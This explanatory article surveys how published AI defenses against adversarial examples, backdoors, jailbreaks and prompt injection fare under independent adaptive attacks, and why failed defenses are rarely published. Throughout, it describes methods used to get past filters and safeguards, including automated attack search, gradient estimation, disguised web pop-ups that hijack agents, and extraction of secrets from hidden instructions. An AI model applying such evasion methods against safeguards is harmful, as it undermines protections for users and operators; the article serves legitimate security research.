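# Failed AI defenses: how often they are reported, and what the reports change

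## What counts as a failed AI defense?

In AI research, a defense is any measure meant to keep people from misusing or manipulating an AI system, or to keep the system itself from doing harm. Researchers publish new defenses every year, and companies build some of them into products. Many later turn out not to work, or to work much less well than their authors thought. It is hard to say exactly when a defense has failed, because that depends on what it was claimed to stop, and these claims differ a good deal.

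Much of the older research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker can often make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by changing the picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The standard defense, adversarial training, is to generate such pictures while the model is being trained and add them to its training data with the correct labels. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defenses from the US standards agency NIST, lists adversarial training among the few approaches that have proved resilient, though it usually makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures.

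Backdoors need a different kind of defense. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a small square of white pixels, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Backdoor detectors try to reconstruct the trigger or examine the finished model for signs of tampering.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, brought two more problems. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection usually comes from a third party, who hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will process and so makes the model act against its user's wishes. Developers respond to both by training models on known attacks and by adding filters, often smaller models that check inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. A defense that a company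 builds into its product is called a safeguard. Xander Davies, who leads the safeguards team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, defines safeguards in the talk *Safeguards in 2025+* as roughly the technical controls that model providers put in place to reduce risk.

### Threat models

No sensible author promises protection against every attack, since an attacker who could change a model's parameters would get past any filter in front of it. Authors are instead supposed to state a threat model, which lists the goals, knowledge, abilities and resources they assume an attacker has. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one it is unclear what experiment could contradict the claim that the defense works.

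For images, failure can be defined exactly. Let *x* be a picture, *D* a measure of the distance between two pictures, and *ε* a small limit. The attacker wins by finding a picture *x′* with *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *ε* that the classifier gets wrong. The defense holds for *x* only if no such *x′* exists. Under one common measure, *ε* is the most the attacker may change any single pixel.

By convention, security researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. This assumption, called Kerckhoffs' principle, still lets the defender keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the secret is easy to replace and hard to extract.

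A defense is broken when someone shows that it fails under the conditions in which its authors said it would hold. Carlini and colleagues hold that if authors claim a defense withstands changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance, an attack that is small only on some other measure does not break it, though the attack may teach people a lot about the defense. Similarly, many backdoor detectors assume that the trigger sits at a fixed place in the picture, and attackers have since built triggers that move. Missing a moving trigger does not count as a break, because the detector's authors declared that limit, but the distinction may matter little to anyone who relied on the detector for protection.

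### Attack success rates

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, which can mean the share of attack attempts that get past the defense or the share of attacked cases in which it fails. These two rates can differ enormously. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The older method had produced one answer to each harmful request, while the newer one had produced 392 and kept the most promising. A defense that stops 99 attempts in 100 may still fail against almost anyone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

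That calculation assumes that every case is equally vulnerable, which isn't true of real systems. The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. When the model was operating a graphical interface, a prompt injection attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt in every case had a 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Turning on safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment the attack never worked, so the success rate for the same model and attack ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on the test conditions.

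Researchers also have to decide whether each attack succeeded. With thousands of answers to grade, they often use another AI model, which makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the grader overcounts one system's failures and undercounts the other's, it reports failure rates of 60% and 46%. They also found problems with the test requests. One collection of "harmful" requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

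### Static and adaptive tests

A static evaluation tests a defense against a fixed list of attacks that people made without knowledge of it. In an adaptive attack, someone designs or tunes the attack against the defense being tested. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) emphasize that the attacker starts after the defense is completely specified. The attacker then uses everything known about the defense and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then repair the defense, the next adaptive attack must account for the repair.

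Suppose a company tests a jailbreak filter on 100 attacks recorded the year before. The filter stops 98 of them, and the company announces an attack success rate of 2%. An attacker could reuse the two attacks that got through, or keep rewording and resubmitting a blocked one, using the refusals to tell which attempts failed. Even if each new wording had only an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% by the 35th try and 99% by the 228th. An attacker who kept the changes that seemed to help should need fewer tries.

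The company's 2% figure is accurate, but it covers only 100 old attacks, written by people who had never encountered this filter. It would be even less informative if the developers had trained the filter on similar attacks. A few hundred tries is also a modest number for an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need under 1,000 queries to fool a classifier without access to its internals, and some of them use only the classifier's final verdict. The company can cap the number of queries or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. If its threat model includes such limits, a fair test has to impose them on the attacker too.

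### What an unsuccessful attack proves

Even a good adaptive test can refute a defense but cannot prove that it works. Suppose a paper claims that no picture within distance *ε* of a given set will fool its classifier. One picture within that distance that does fool it refutes the claim, but no experiment can establish the claim, because it covers every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that the same is true of computer security in general, where an observation can show that something is insecure but never that it is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online shop for fifteen years without incident. This does not show that the password is safe, or that the usual advice against such passwords is wrong.

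Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker does not pick inputs at random. This is why *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that an experiment can at best fail to prove a defense broken. The adaptive attacks in that paper got past twelve published defenses.

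A failed attack is still some evidence that a defense works, and how much depends on who tried and how hard. In July 2026, the AI safety organization FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood everything the testers ran. The testers found no universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide variety of harmful requests, below an estimated $14,000. Yet according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that got it to help with cyberattacks. The two reports are compatible, because FAR.AI measured only what its own methods could do up to a certain price, and other people have other methods. After 6,000 attempts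 at prompt injection failed, the programmer Willison (2026) concluded that training against such attacks does seem to make them much harder, but that he would still not deploy a system in which one success could cause irreversible damage.

A mathematical proof reduces doubt about a defense but doesn't remove it, because the proof holds only under its assumptions. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, a small operating system core. Researchers proved that information in seL4 could flow only as the security policy allowed. Spectre, a flaw discovered five years later in the processors that run such software, violated this property. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs about neural networks also generally cover only a specific set of examples, so they guarantee nothing about new images.

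A single successful attack refutes a claim about a defense only if the attack stays within the threat model, the result is graded correctly, and the claim is that the defense stops all such attacks. If a company claims only that its filter stops 95% of attempts, one success does not refute the claim, and a critic would need a fair sample of attempts.

### Defenses that fail and still help

A defense may fail its strongest claim and still make attacks harder. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that every frontier model tested could still be jailbroken, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. The news site UKTN (2025), covering the AI Security Institute's trends report, similarly reported a roughly 40-fold improvement, with no system free of vulnerabilities. In FAR.AI's test, the cost of a jailbreak differed more than a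 hundredfold between models that could all loosely be called "breakable".

Researchers disagree about whether a defense that can be broken is still useful if breaking it takes a lot of effort. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether defenses work, not how long they last. They don't think a defense is much of a barrier if it can be broken with a day's work on rented machines, but they grant that filters can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Vassilev and colleagues also see value in testing that closes off enough routes to put an attack beyond what most attackers can manage. The case for making attacks harder seems strongest where each attacker has to start from scratch. It is weaker for universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that took one person seven hours to find may take the next person a minute to copy.

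### Three kinds of failure

People who say that AI defenses often fail may mean any of three different events, and different people know about each.

Sometimes a research group builds a defense, finds that it does not help and moves on. The group has a negative result, a finding that a method does not do what its inventors hoped or claimed. This differs from a broken defense because the group never made a public claim for anyone to refute. Usually only the group and a few colleagues know about the result, so only they could report it. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) says that in machine learning generally, inventors may quickly drop a new method that does not beat existing ones on a standard test, since they expect no one to publish it.

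In other cases the authors do publish, and someone later breaks the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, all of whose authors had already tried adaptive attacks. Until the break, even the authors may not know that anything is wrong. But the claim is public, and anyone with the skill and patience can test it and report what they find. Carlini and colleagues mention one such project in which the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them.

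A safeguard can also fail after a company has put it into a product, whether in a test or in ordinary use. Knowledge of these failures is scattered. The company has its logs and internal tests, outside testers know what they found, and successful attackers have good reason to keep quiet. The trade site CybersecAsia describes two cases from 2026 that became public. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, which led to US export controls and a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic brought it back with a new filter that, by its account, blocks that exploit more than 99% of the time. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours. As an example of failure in everyday use, Vassilev and colleagues describe a man in New Jersey who used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past a face recognition service. The public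 learned of it from federal prosecutors in a fraud case.

The same defense can go through more than one of these histories, as when a company adopts a published method that later breaks. The histories still have to be counted separately, because they are published at very different rates. Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to write up positive results, and of journals and conferences to accept them, more often than negative ones. Karl and colleagues think it affects papers that expose a flaw in an established method less than papers that report a new method's failure to deliver. If they are right, a break of a famous defense has a fair chance of being published, while the quiet abandonment of an obscure one is very unlikely to be. Some other sciences try to counter the bias through preregistration, in which researchers publicly fix their question, method and measure of success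 before they know the results. Without something similar, a reader of the published literature cannot tell whether nobody has tried an idea or several groups have tried and dropped it.

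## How often do published defenses fail independent tests?

When outside researchers design attacks for each defense in a published group, most of the defenses usually fail. This happened with defenses for image classifiers from 2017 onward and for language models from 2025. Nobody knows what share of all published defenses would fail, because researchers have attacked only a small, non-random sample.

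### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The first of these group studies, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), tested ten detectors, which are programs that try to spot adversarial examples and reject them. The detectors came from the first seven papers to propose them, and all ten failed. Six did much worse than believed even against an attack that ignored the detector. When Carlini and Wagner attacked with full knowledge of each detector, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

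One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of digits when the attacker did not try to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to fool the detector too, they succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, tested nine defenses from papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The nine were all those whose creators claimed, without mathematical proof, that they worked even against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Six of the defenses failed completely and one failed in part.

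All seven defenses failed because they relied on making the classifier's gradient useless to attackers, for example by altering the picture at random before classifying it. The gradient shows how each pixel should change to push the classifier toward a mistake, and attackers usually compute it to find adversarial examples. Without a useful gradient, standard attacks got stuck, which made the defenses look robust. Once the three researchers found ways to estimate a usable gradient, four of the seven defenses, taken on their own, left the classifier with 0% accuracy on attacked pictures. The two defenses that survived were both versions of adversarial training. With the better known of them, the classifier was right on only 47% of attacked pictures, but this did not contradict its authors' claims.

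Most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues tested gave no real protection. They chose each defense to illustrate a different idea and reported on every one they had first selected, so the results don't leave out any that proved hard to break. Before publishing, they contacted the defenses' authors. One group never replied, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked.

Across the three studies, 30 of 32 defenses failed at least in part. The first two studies are the better guide to how common failure was, because the researchers tested every defense that met a simple rule instead of choosing targets one by one. In those two, 17 of 19 failed, but the samples are small. If the nine ICLR papers were a random sample of similar defenses, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from 40% to 97%. Nicholas Carlini was an author of all three studies, so they show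 what a few specialists could break, and a typical attacker might have managed less.

### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in October 2025. The fourteen authors, again including Carlini, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities and some smaller organizations. They chose twelve recent defenses to cover a wide range of techniques rather than to form a representative sample.

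Three of the twelve defenses change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective instruction tuned against known jailbreaks. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model itself on examples of attacks. Four more, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, are filters that use a separate program to screen what goes into or comes out of the model.

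The last two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. MELON runs an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) a second time without the user's request. If the agent still tries to take the same actions, MELON treats this as evidence that the instructions came from the material the agent read.

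The researchers attacked each defense with whichever of their methods they thought most likely to work. In all the automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results, keeps the best attempts and revises them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that each had beaten the defense and not just the scoring program.

Published defenses often did much worse in independent tests than in their own papers. The MetaSecAlign paper reported an attack success rate of 2% on a static benchmark, but the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. The Data Sentinel paper reported that the defense missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case and made the model do the attacker's task about as accurately as a model with no defense. Their attack success rates were 100% against StruQ and Circuit Breakers and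 98% against RPO.

They tested the other defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office work with simulated email, chat and travel tools, and some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The table gives their results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The static figures come from their own runs of one standard attack, not from the defenses' inventors. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

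| Defense | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Several of these defenses hardly helped even against the static attack. Only MELON and PIGuard stopped it entirely, and both made the agent much less useful. The baseline for judging a defense against a determined attacker is the undefended model's result under the same adaptive attack, which is the 100% in the first row. By that measure PIGuard blocked some attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as before.

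The results also depend on the underlying model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defense. A developer testing a new filter on that model with that attack would have measured a perfect score and might have credited the filter. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against undefended GPT-5 Mini, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The researchers think a larger budget would have raised these figures, but they did not test this.

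The tests of the filters may have given the attacker too much help, because the automated attack received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider attacking a commercial product might never see. A contest that the researchers ran alongside the automated tests partly addresses this concern. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, each with its own mix of model, task and sometimes a defense. They could watch the agent work, but nobody told them whether a defense was in place. According to Nasr and colleagues, at least one contestant beat each challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the contestants together succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%.

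Individual attempts usually failed, though. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.3% of submissions worked, compared with 2.7% when the model had no defense. For PromptGuard, the success rate was higher with the filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The rules rewarded the shortest successful attack, so contestants who found one kept submitting trimmed versions, and each version that worked counted as another success. The higher rate therefore isn't enough to conclude that the filter helped attackers.

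### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Seven months before that study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses against prompt injection and broke them all, with attack success rates above 50% in every case. One defense was a filter that flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% or 10% of the adaptive ones, depending on the agent.

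The test was narrow, covering only 100 cases and two small models, and the attacker had complete access to both the agent and the defense. The original attacks succeeded against one of the two agents only 9% of the time, even with no defense. Adaptive attacks succeeded against that agent more than 50% of the time with defenses in place, so they must have overcome the model's own resistance as well as the defense. Zhan and colleagues did not report how well the adaptive attacks would have worked without a defense, so it is hard to tell how much each defense helped.

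In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defenses against several static and several adaptive attacks, and recorded the most successful attack of each kind for each defense. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate of these attacks was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

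These gaps may be overstated, because the static and adaptive attacks were tested on different cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, and the adaptive attacks, which cost far more to run, on 40 that He and colleagues describe as a "vulnerable subset". They were also introducing their own defense, so they had some reason to want the older ones to look weak. Yet they reported much lower attack success rates than Nasr's group, which had tested all seven of these defenses among its twelve. The three with the best static scores, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks in the newer test, compared with 71% to 96% in the earlier one. The two tests used different models and attack methods, so the discrepancy does not mean that either set of figures is wrong.

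Developers sometimes find such a collapse in their own work. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a detector that uses a method from biology for matching similar sequences. The detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after Munirathinam rewrote them with its workings in mind.

The most recent group test of defenses for web-browsing agents is from November 2026. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 web pages with pop-ups that looked like ordinary login, verification or permission requests but led to an attacker's page or download. They tested ten defenses on an agent that sees only screenshots and eleven on one that can also read the page's code. After at most ten rounds of adaptation, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both agents.

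That average is a poor measure of adaptation's effect, however, because most of the defenses had already failed without it. With no defense and no adaptation, the pop-ups fooled the two agents 92.0% and 89.3% of the time, and most defenses left those rates almost unchanged. Adaptation made a large difference only where a defense had been lowering the success rate. SnapGuard, which looks for signs of injection in screenshots, had held the rate to 24.3% on the screenshot agent, and adaptive attacks raised it to 78.3%. For a method that shows the model examples of cautious behavior, the rate on the same agent rose from 36.9% to 69.8%.

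Some of these failures may not strictly count as breaks. Several of the defenses had been almost perfect against an older set of pop-ups that openly stated what the attacker wanted. The new pages hid the harmful destination where no screenshot would show it, so a detector that sees only screenshots had little evidence of the attack. The detector's threat model can be read as either including or excluding such pages.

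Zhang and colleagues also measured false alarms, which can deter users even when a defense stops attacks. DeAction, a guard that checks whether each action fits the user's request, was one of the few defenses to reduce attacks on the agent that reads page code, but it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with that agent. The researchers then retrained another detector on their own attack pages. It stopped all the standard pop-ups, but for the same agent its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%.

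### Defenses that held

A few defenses have held up in adaptive tests, but they support only narrow claims. For example, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested ways to protect secrets, such as passwords, that developers put into a chatbot's hidden instructions. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an automated attacker tried to extract three such secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine setups, one with no defense. Telling the model never to reveal the secrets worked until round 49, with ten attacks per round. Putting the security rules both before and after the other instructions worked until round 277. A simple output filter, which blocks any answer containing text from the hidden instructions, never leaked. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000.

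The result is weaker than it sounds because the filter and the scoring used nearly the same test. The filter blocked answers that copied the hidden text, and only answers that copied it counted as leaks. If the model had spelled a password backward or described it in other words, the filter would have let the answer through and the scoring would have missed the leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also work mainly for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and they recommend its product in the paper. They showed that a filter can reliably stop a model from repeating a known string word for word. This is useful, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of failure, such as an agent sending an email to the wrong person.

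The researchers also tested all the defenses together, except the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 extracted some information, but the most successful scored 0.1, when a single complete secret was worth 0.3. So no attack extracted a whole secret, even though each of these defenses had failed badly on its own. This result deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because it fits poorly with the conclusion that every defense relying on the model eventually broke.

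Other developers try to limit what an agent can do, even if an attack misleads the model. Progent checks each action against a list of permissions before the agent carries it out. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested it on part of AgentDojo in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Static attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an adaptive attack aimed at Progent's weakest point, a language model that updates the list of permissions. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

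That 2.6% is not comparable to the 90% and more that adaptive attacks reached against filters, because the tests were too different. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and a single handwritten attack, which did no better than the static one and may have been a poor attack. They did not try automated optimization, the most effective method elsewhere. In one of the three simulated workplaces, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the results there could not show whether the defense worked. The agent also became much less useful, completing 27.1% of its tasks under attack instead of 45.2%. The researchers, whose company is building security tools of the same general type, call the result preliminary and say it does not prove that such defenses are harder to break.

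Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out a related group of defenses, such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Hidden instructions cannot add new steps to that plan, so the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The twelve failures therefore do not cover the kind of defense with the best chance of holding. These defenses are limited, however, because an agent often cannot know what to do until it has read something. For example, they prevent an agent from doing whatever the latest email from the boss requires, even when the user has asked for that.

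He and his colleagues also report good results for their own defense, which trains the model to reason about whether each action serves the user's request. It kept the success rate of all six of their adaptive attacks below 10%. But many of the broken defenses also did well when their inventors tested them, so this result will be more informative once others have tried to break the defense.

### Why there is no overall failure rate

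Calculating the share of defenses that fail requires knowing how many there are. The best available count comes from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). To build a large collection of image defenses for testing AI agents, they started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. Automatic filters reduced these to 1,652 papers that might describe a defense against adversarial examples. They then selected by hand 211 that certainly did, that came with code and that differed enough from one another. They got the code running for 46 of these. They also note that other researchers have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses of this kind to be ineffective.

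The failure rate is about 2% if we divide thirty by 1,652, and 94% if we divide the failures in the three early group studies by the number of defenses tested, but neither figure is the share of defenses that fail.

The 2% is too low, mainly because it counts every untested defense as a success. The denominator is also wrong, because many of the 1,652 papers may not describe a defense at all. The researchers selected them with a language model, which they set to include doubtful cases so as not to miss real defenses. The thirty known failures are an undercount too. According to Carlini and colleagues, academics do not usually regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, which is why published breaks tend to come in batches of eight, ten or thirteen. Someone who breaks only one defense may never write it up.

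The 94% figure has the opposite problem, because researchers who want to publish an attack have good reason to pick defenses that they expect to break or whose failure would be instructive. They may also be less likely to write about a defense they failed to break, since a failed attack proves little. Tramèr's group avoided part of this problem by reporting on every defense it selected, but it still chose the defenses. Nobody has checked whether defenses that attract specialists' attention, usually because a leading conference accepted them or because many people use them, are better or worse than the rest.

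Most defenses fall between these two groups. Even if all thirty known failures were among the 211 selected papers, they would show only that at least 14% of the 211 had failed. The true share could be almost anything above that, because most of the others would have no independent result. Many would be hard to test now. Carlini and colleagues could not run the code for 165 of the 211 papers after a few hours of work on each, mostly because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. They stress that this does not make the papers wrong.

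Counting defenses is partly a matter of judgment. Dozens of papers propose variants of adversarial training that differ in how the training works but hardly differ to an attacker. If each variant counts separately, one successful attack could add dozens of failures to the total, or one robust idea dozens of successes. Tests of language model defenses are also hard to count because different teams keep attacking the same few. The studies by Zhan, Nasr and He list 27 defenses in total, but all seven of He's were already in Nasr's, and Zhan's eight also overlap with Nasr's, including Protect AI's detector and a version of Prompt Sandwiching. The image census also doesn't cover other kinds of protection, such as Glaze, a tool that artists use to keep image generators from copying their style.

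Skilled attackers have usually succeeded when they chose a defense that relies on a model to recognize or resist attacks and tailored their methods to it. These results are a good reason to distrust a new defense of this kind if its inventors tested it only on old attacks, but they don't show how many of the untested defenses work.

To estimate a real failure rate, researchers would have to draw defenses at random and attack each one with similar effort. Human experts are too few and too expensive for that, but AI agents might make it feasible. Carlini and colleagues gave agents the code of 51 defenses from 46 papers and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51, meaning it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At the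 higher price, attacking all 211 selected defenses would cost under $800, assuming their code ran.

The 21% success rate reflects the agents' abilities more than the defenses' strength. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. On 24 defenses rewritten in clean, simple code for a training course, an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time. The researchers also warn against treating any one success as a definitive break, because they applied standard limits on how much an image could change and sometimes used simplified versions of a defense or settings that were not ideal.

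These agents used models from early 2025, so their results are a poor guide to what newer models can do. If an agent could reliably repair old code and adapt its attacks, researchers could routinely test defenses before publishing them. If someone published the results for every defense tested, including those the agent failed to break, these tests could also provide the missing denominator for the failure rate.

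## Why do researchers publish so few failed defenses?

Nobody knows how many defenses researchers have built, found useless and never written about. The usual explanation for why they don't publish these failures is that a paper about one takes months to write, is hard to get accepted and does little for anyone's career. Most of the evidence for this is indirect because it comes from other fields.

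### Counting what is missing

The closest count comes from research on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined the abstracts of the 400 articles that cited one well-known paper in that field. Of the 232 abstracts that gave experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

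These numbers could arise without anyone hiding failures, because authors use abstracts to present their best findings, and a field in which most ideas worked would produce similar figures. So McGreivy and Hakim also compared two groups of articles. In the first group, of 76 articles, the authors claimed that their program was faster or needed less computation than standard methods. In the second, of 60, the authors used a technique that specialists know to be much slower. They must have noticed this, because they had run a standard method to check their program's accuracy. In the first group, 80% of the abstracts compared efficiency with standard methods. In the second, 8% did, and only 12% of the articles made the comparison anywhere.

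Many of the favorable comparisons were also unfair. Of the 76 articles claiming an advantage, 60 compared their program with a weak competitor, for example a standard method set to be far more accurate, and therefore slower, than the comparison required. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger competitor, and the standard method did better in seven.

Researchers who test a defense only against old attacks also make the test too easy, and may publish a failure as a success without knowing it. Some of the missing negative results may therefore have been published as positive ones. But McGreivy and Hakim say that their evidence of biased reporting isn't proof, and that they don't know whether the problem is as bad even in neighboring areas of physics, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to AI defenses.

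There seems to be no comparable count for AI safety or security. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) comes closest. It checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for common mistakes in method and found at least three in every paper. This measures how often published work is flawed but doesn't show how much work went unpublished.

Psychology allows a better comparison because some of its journals accept papers, called registered reports, before the results exist. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), which summarizes research on publication bias, reports that 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers had positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, so publication bias may not explain all of the 52-point difference.

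Surveys can cover unpublished work directly. For *The state of null results* (2025), the publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers from all the major disciplines about null results, which it defines as findings that do not support the hypothesis being tested. Of those surveyed, 53% had worked on a project that produced mostly or only null results. Among researchers with such results, 68% had shared some of them, often only in conversation or at a conference, and 30% had submitted a paper based mainly on them to a journal.

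The share of null results that reach a journal is probably well below 30%, because the survey counts a researcher who wrote up one of five failed projects as having submitted, and because people who care about the subject were more likely to respond. Engineers and materials scientists were the least open, with 36% never having tried to share a null result. The survey does not list computer science separately, so AI researchers could be more or less open than that.

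### What discourages researchers

Researchers' most common worry is that the paper will be rejected. Conferences ask reviewers to judge whether a paper is new, significant and relevant, which is much harder than checking whether a method beat the previous best score. Karl and colleagues think reviewers have come to rely on the score instead. They also think that, as a result, researchers who have to publish regularly tend to avoid ideas that are likely to fail, so some negative results are missing because nobody ran the experiment.

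In the Springer Nature survey, 82% of respondents agreed that journals are less likely to accept null results. They may be too pessimistic, since 58% of the 2,119 who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results said that a journal had eventually accepted their most recent one. But researchers presumably submit their strongest null results, and acceptance can take a long time. One medical researcher in Denmark described being rejected after two rounds of review, spending two years sending the paper to eleven more journals, and finally having to give it a more positive angle to get it published.

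The work involved also deters researchers. They can often publish a defense that seems to work without fully understanding why it does, but if it fails, readers will want to know whether the idea or the code was bad, and finding out takes more experiments on something the group has already given up on. Judging by the survey, this matters less than the fear of rejection. Among researchers who had null results and thought such results worth sharing but had never tried to publish them, 69% expected journals to refuse them, 52% did not know where to submit them, and 20% said that publishing them would take too much time. These concerns are connected, since a month spent on a paper seems much harder to justify if the paper is unlikely to be accepted.

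Publishing a failed defense can go against researchers' own interests. McGreivy and Hakim point out that careers and well-paid jobs in their field depend on the belief that machine learning will be useful for science, and that negative results undermine this belief. A group that has raised money to develop a certain kind of defense has a similar reason not to report that it failed. Researchers at companies may also need their employer's permission to publish. Karl and colleagues cite an economic model in which rival researchers do better by publishing their negative results, but only if the competition is not too fierce. When only the winner is rewarded, a group gains by letting its rivals spend time on an approach it already knows doesn't work.

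Researchers can publish a break of someone else's defense more easily than a failure of their own, though usually only as part of a batch. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, used their thirteen cases to draw general lessons about how to test defenses. They stressed that they were judging the original tests and did not mean that the ideas behind the defenses had no merit. Publishing in batches makes for better papers but delays the results. A researcher who breaks one defense may wait until there are several more breaks to report, while other people keep building on the broken defense. If the researcher never finds enough other breaks, the first may stay unpublished.

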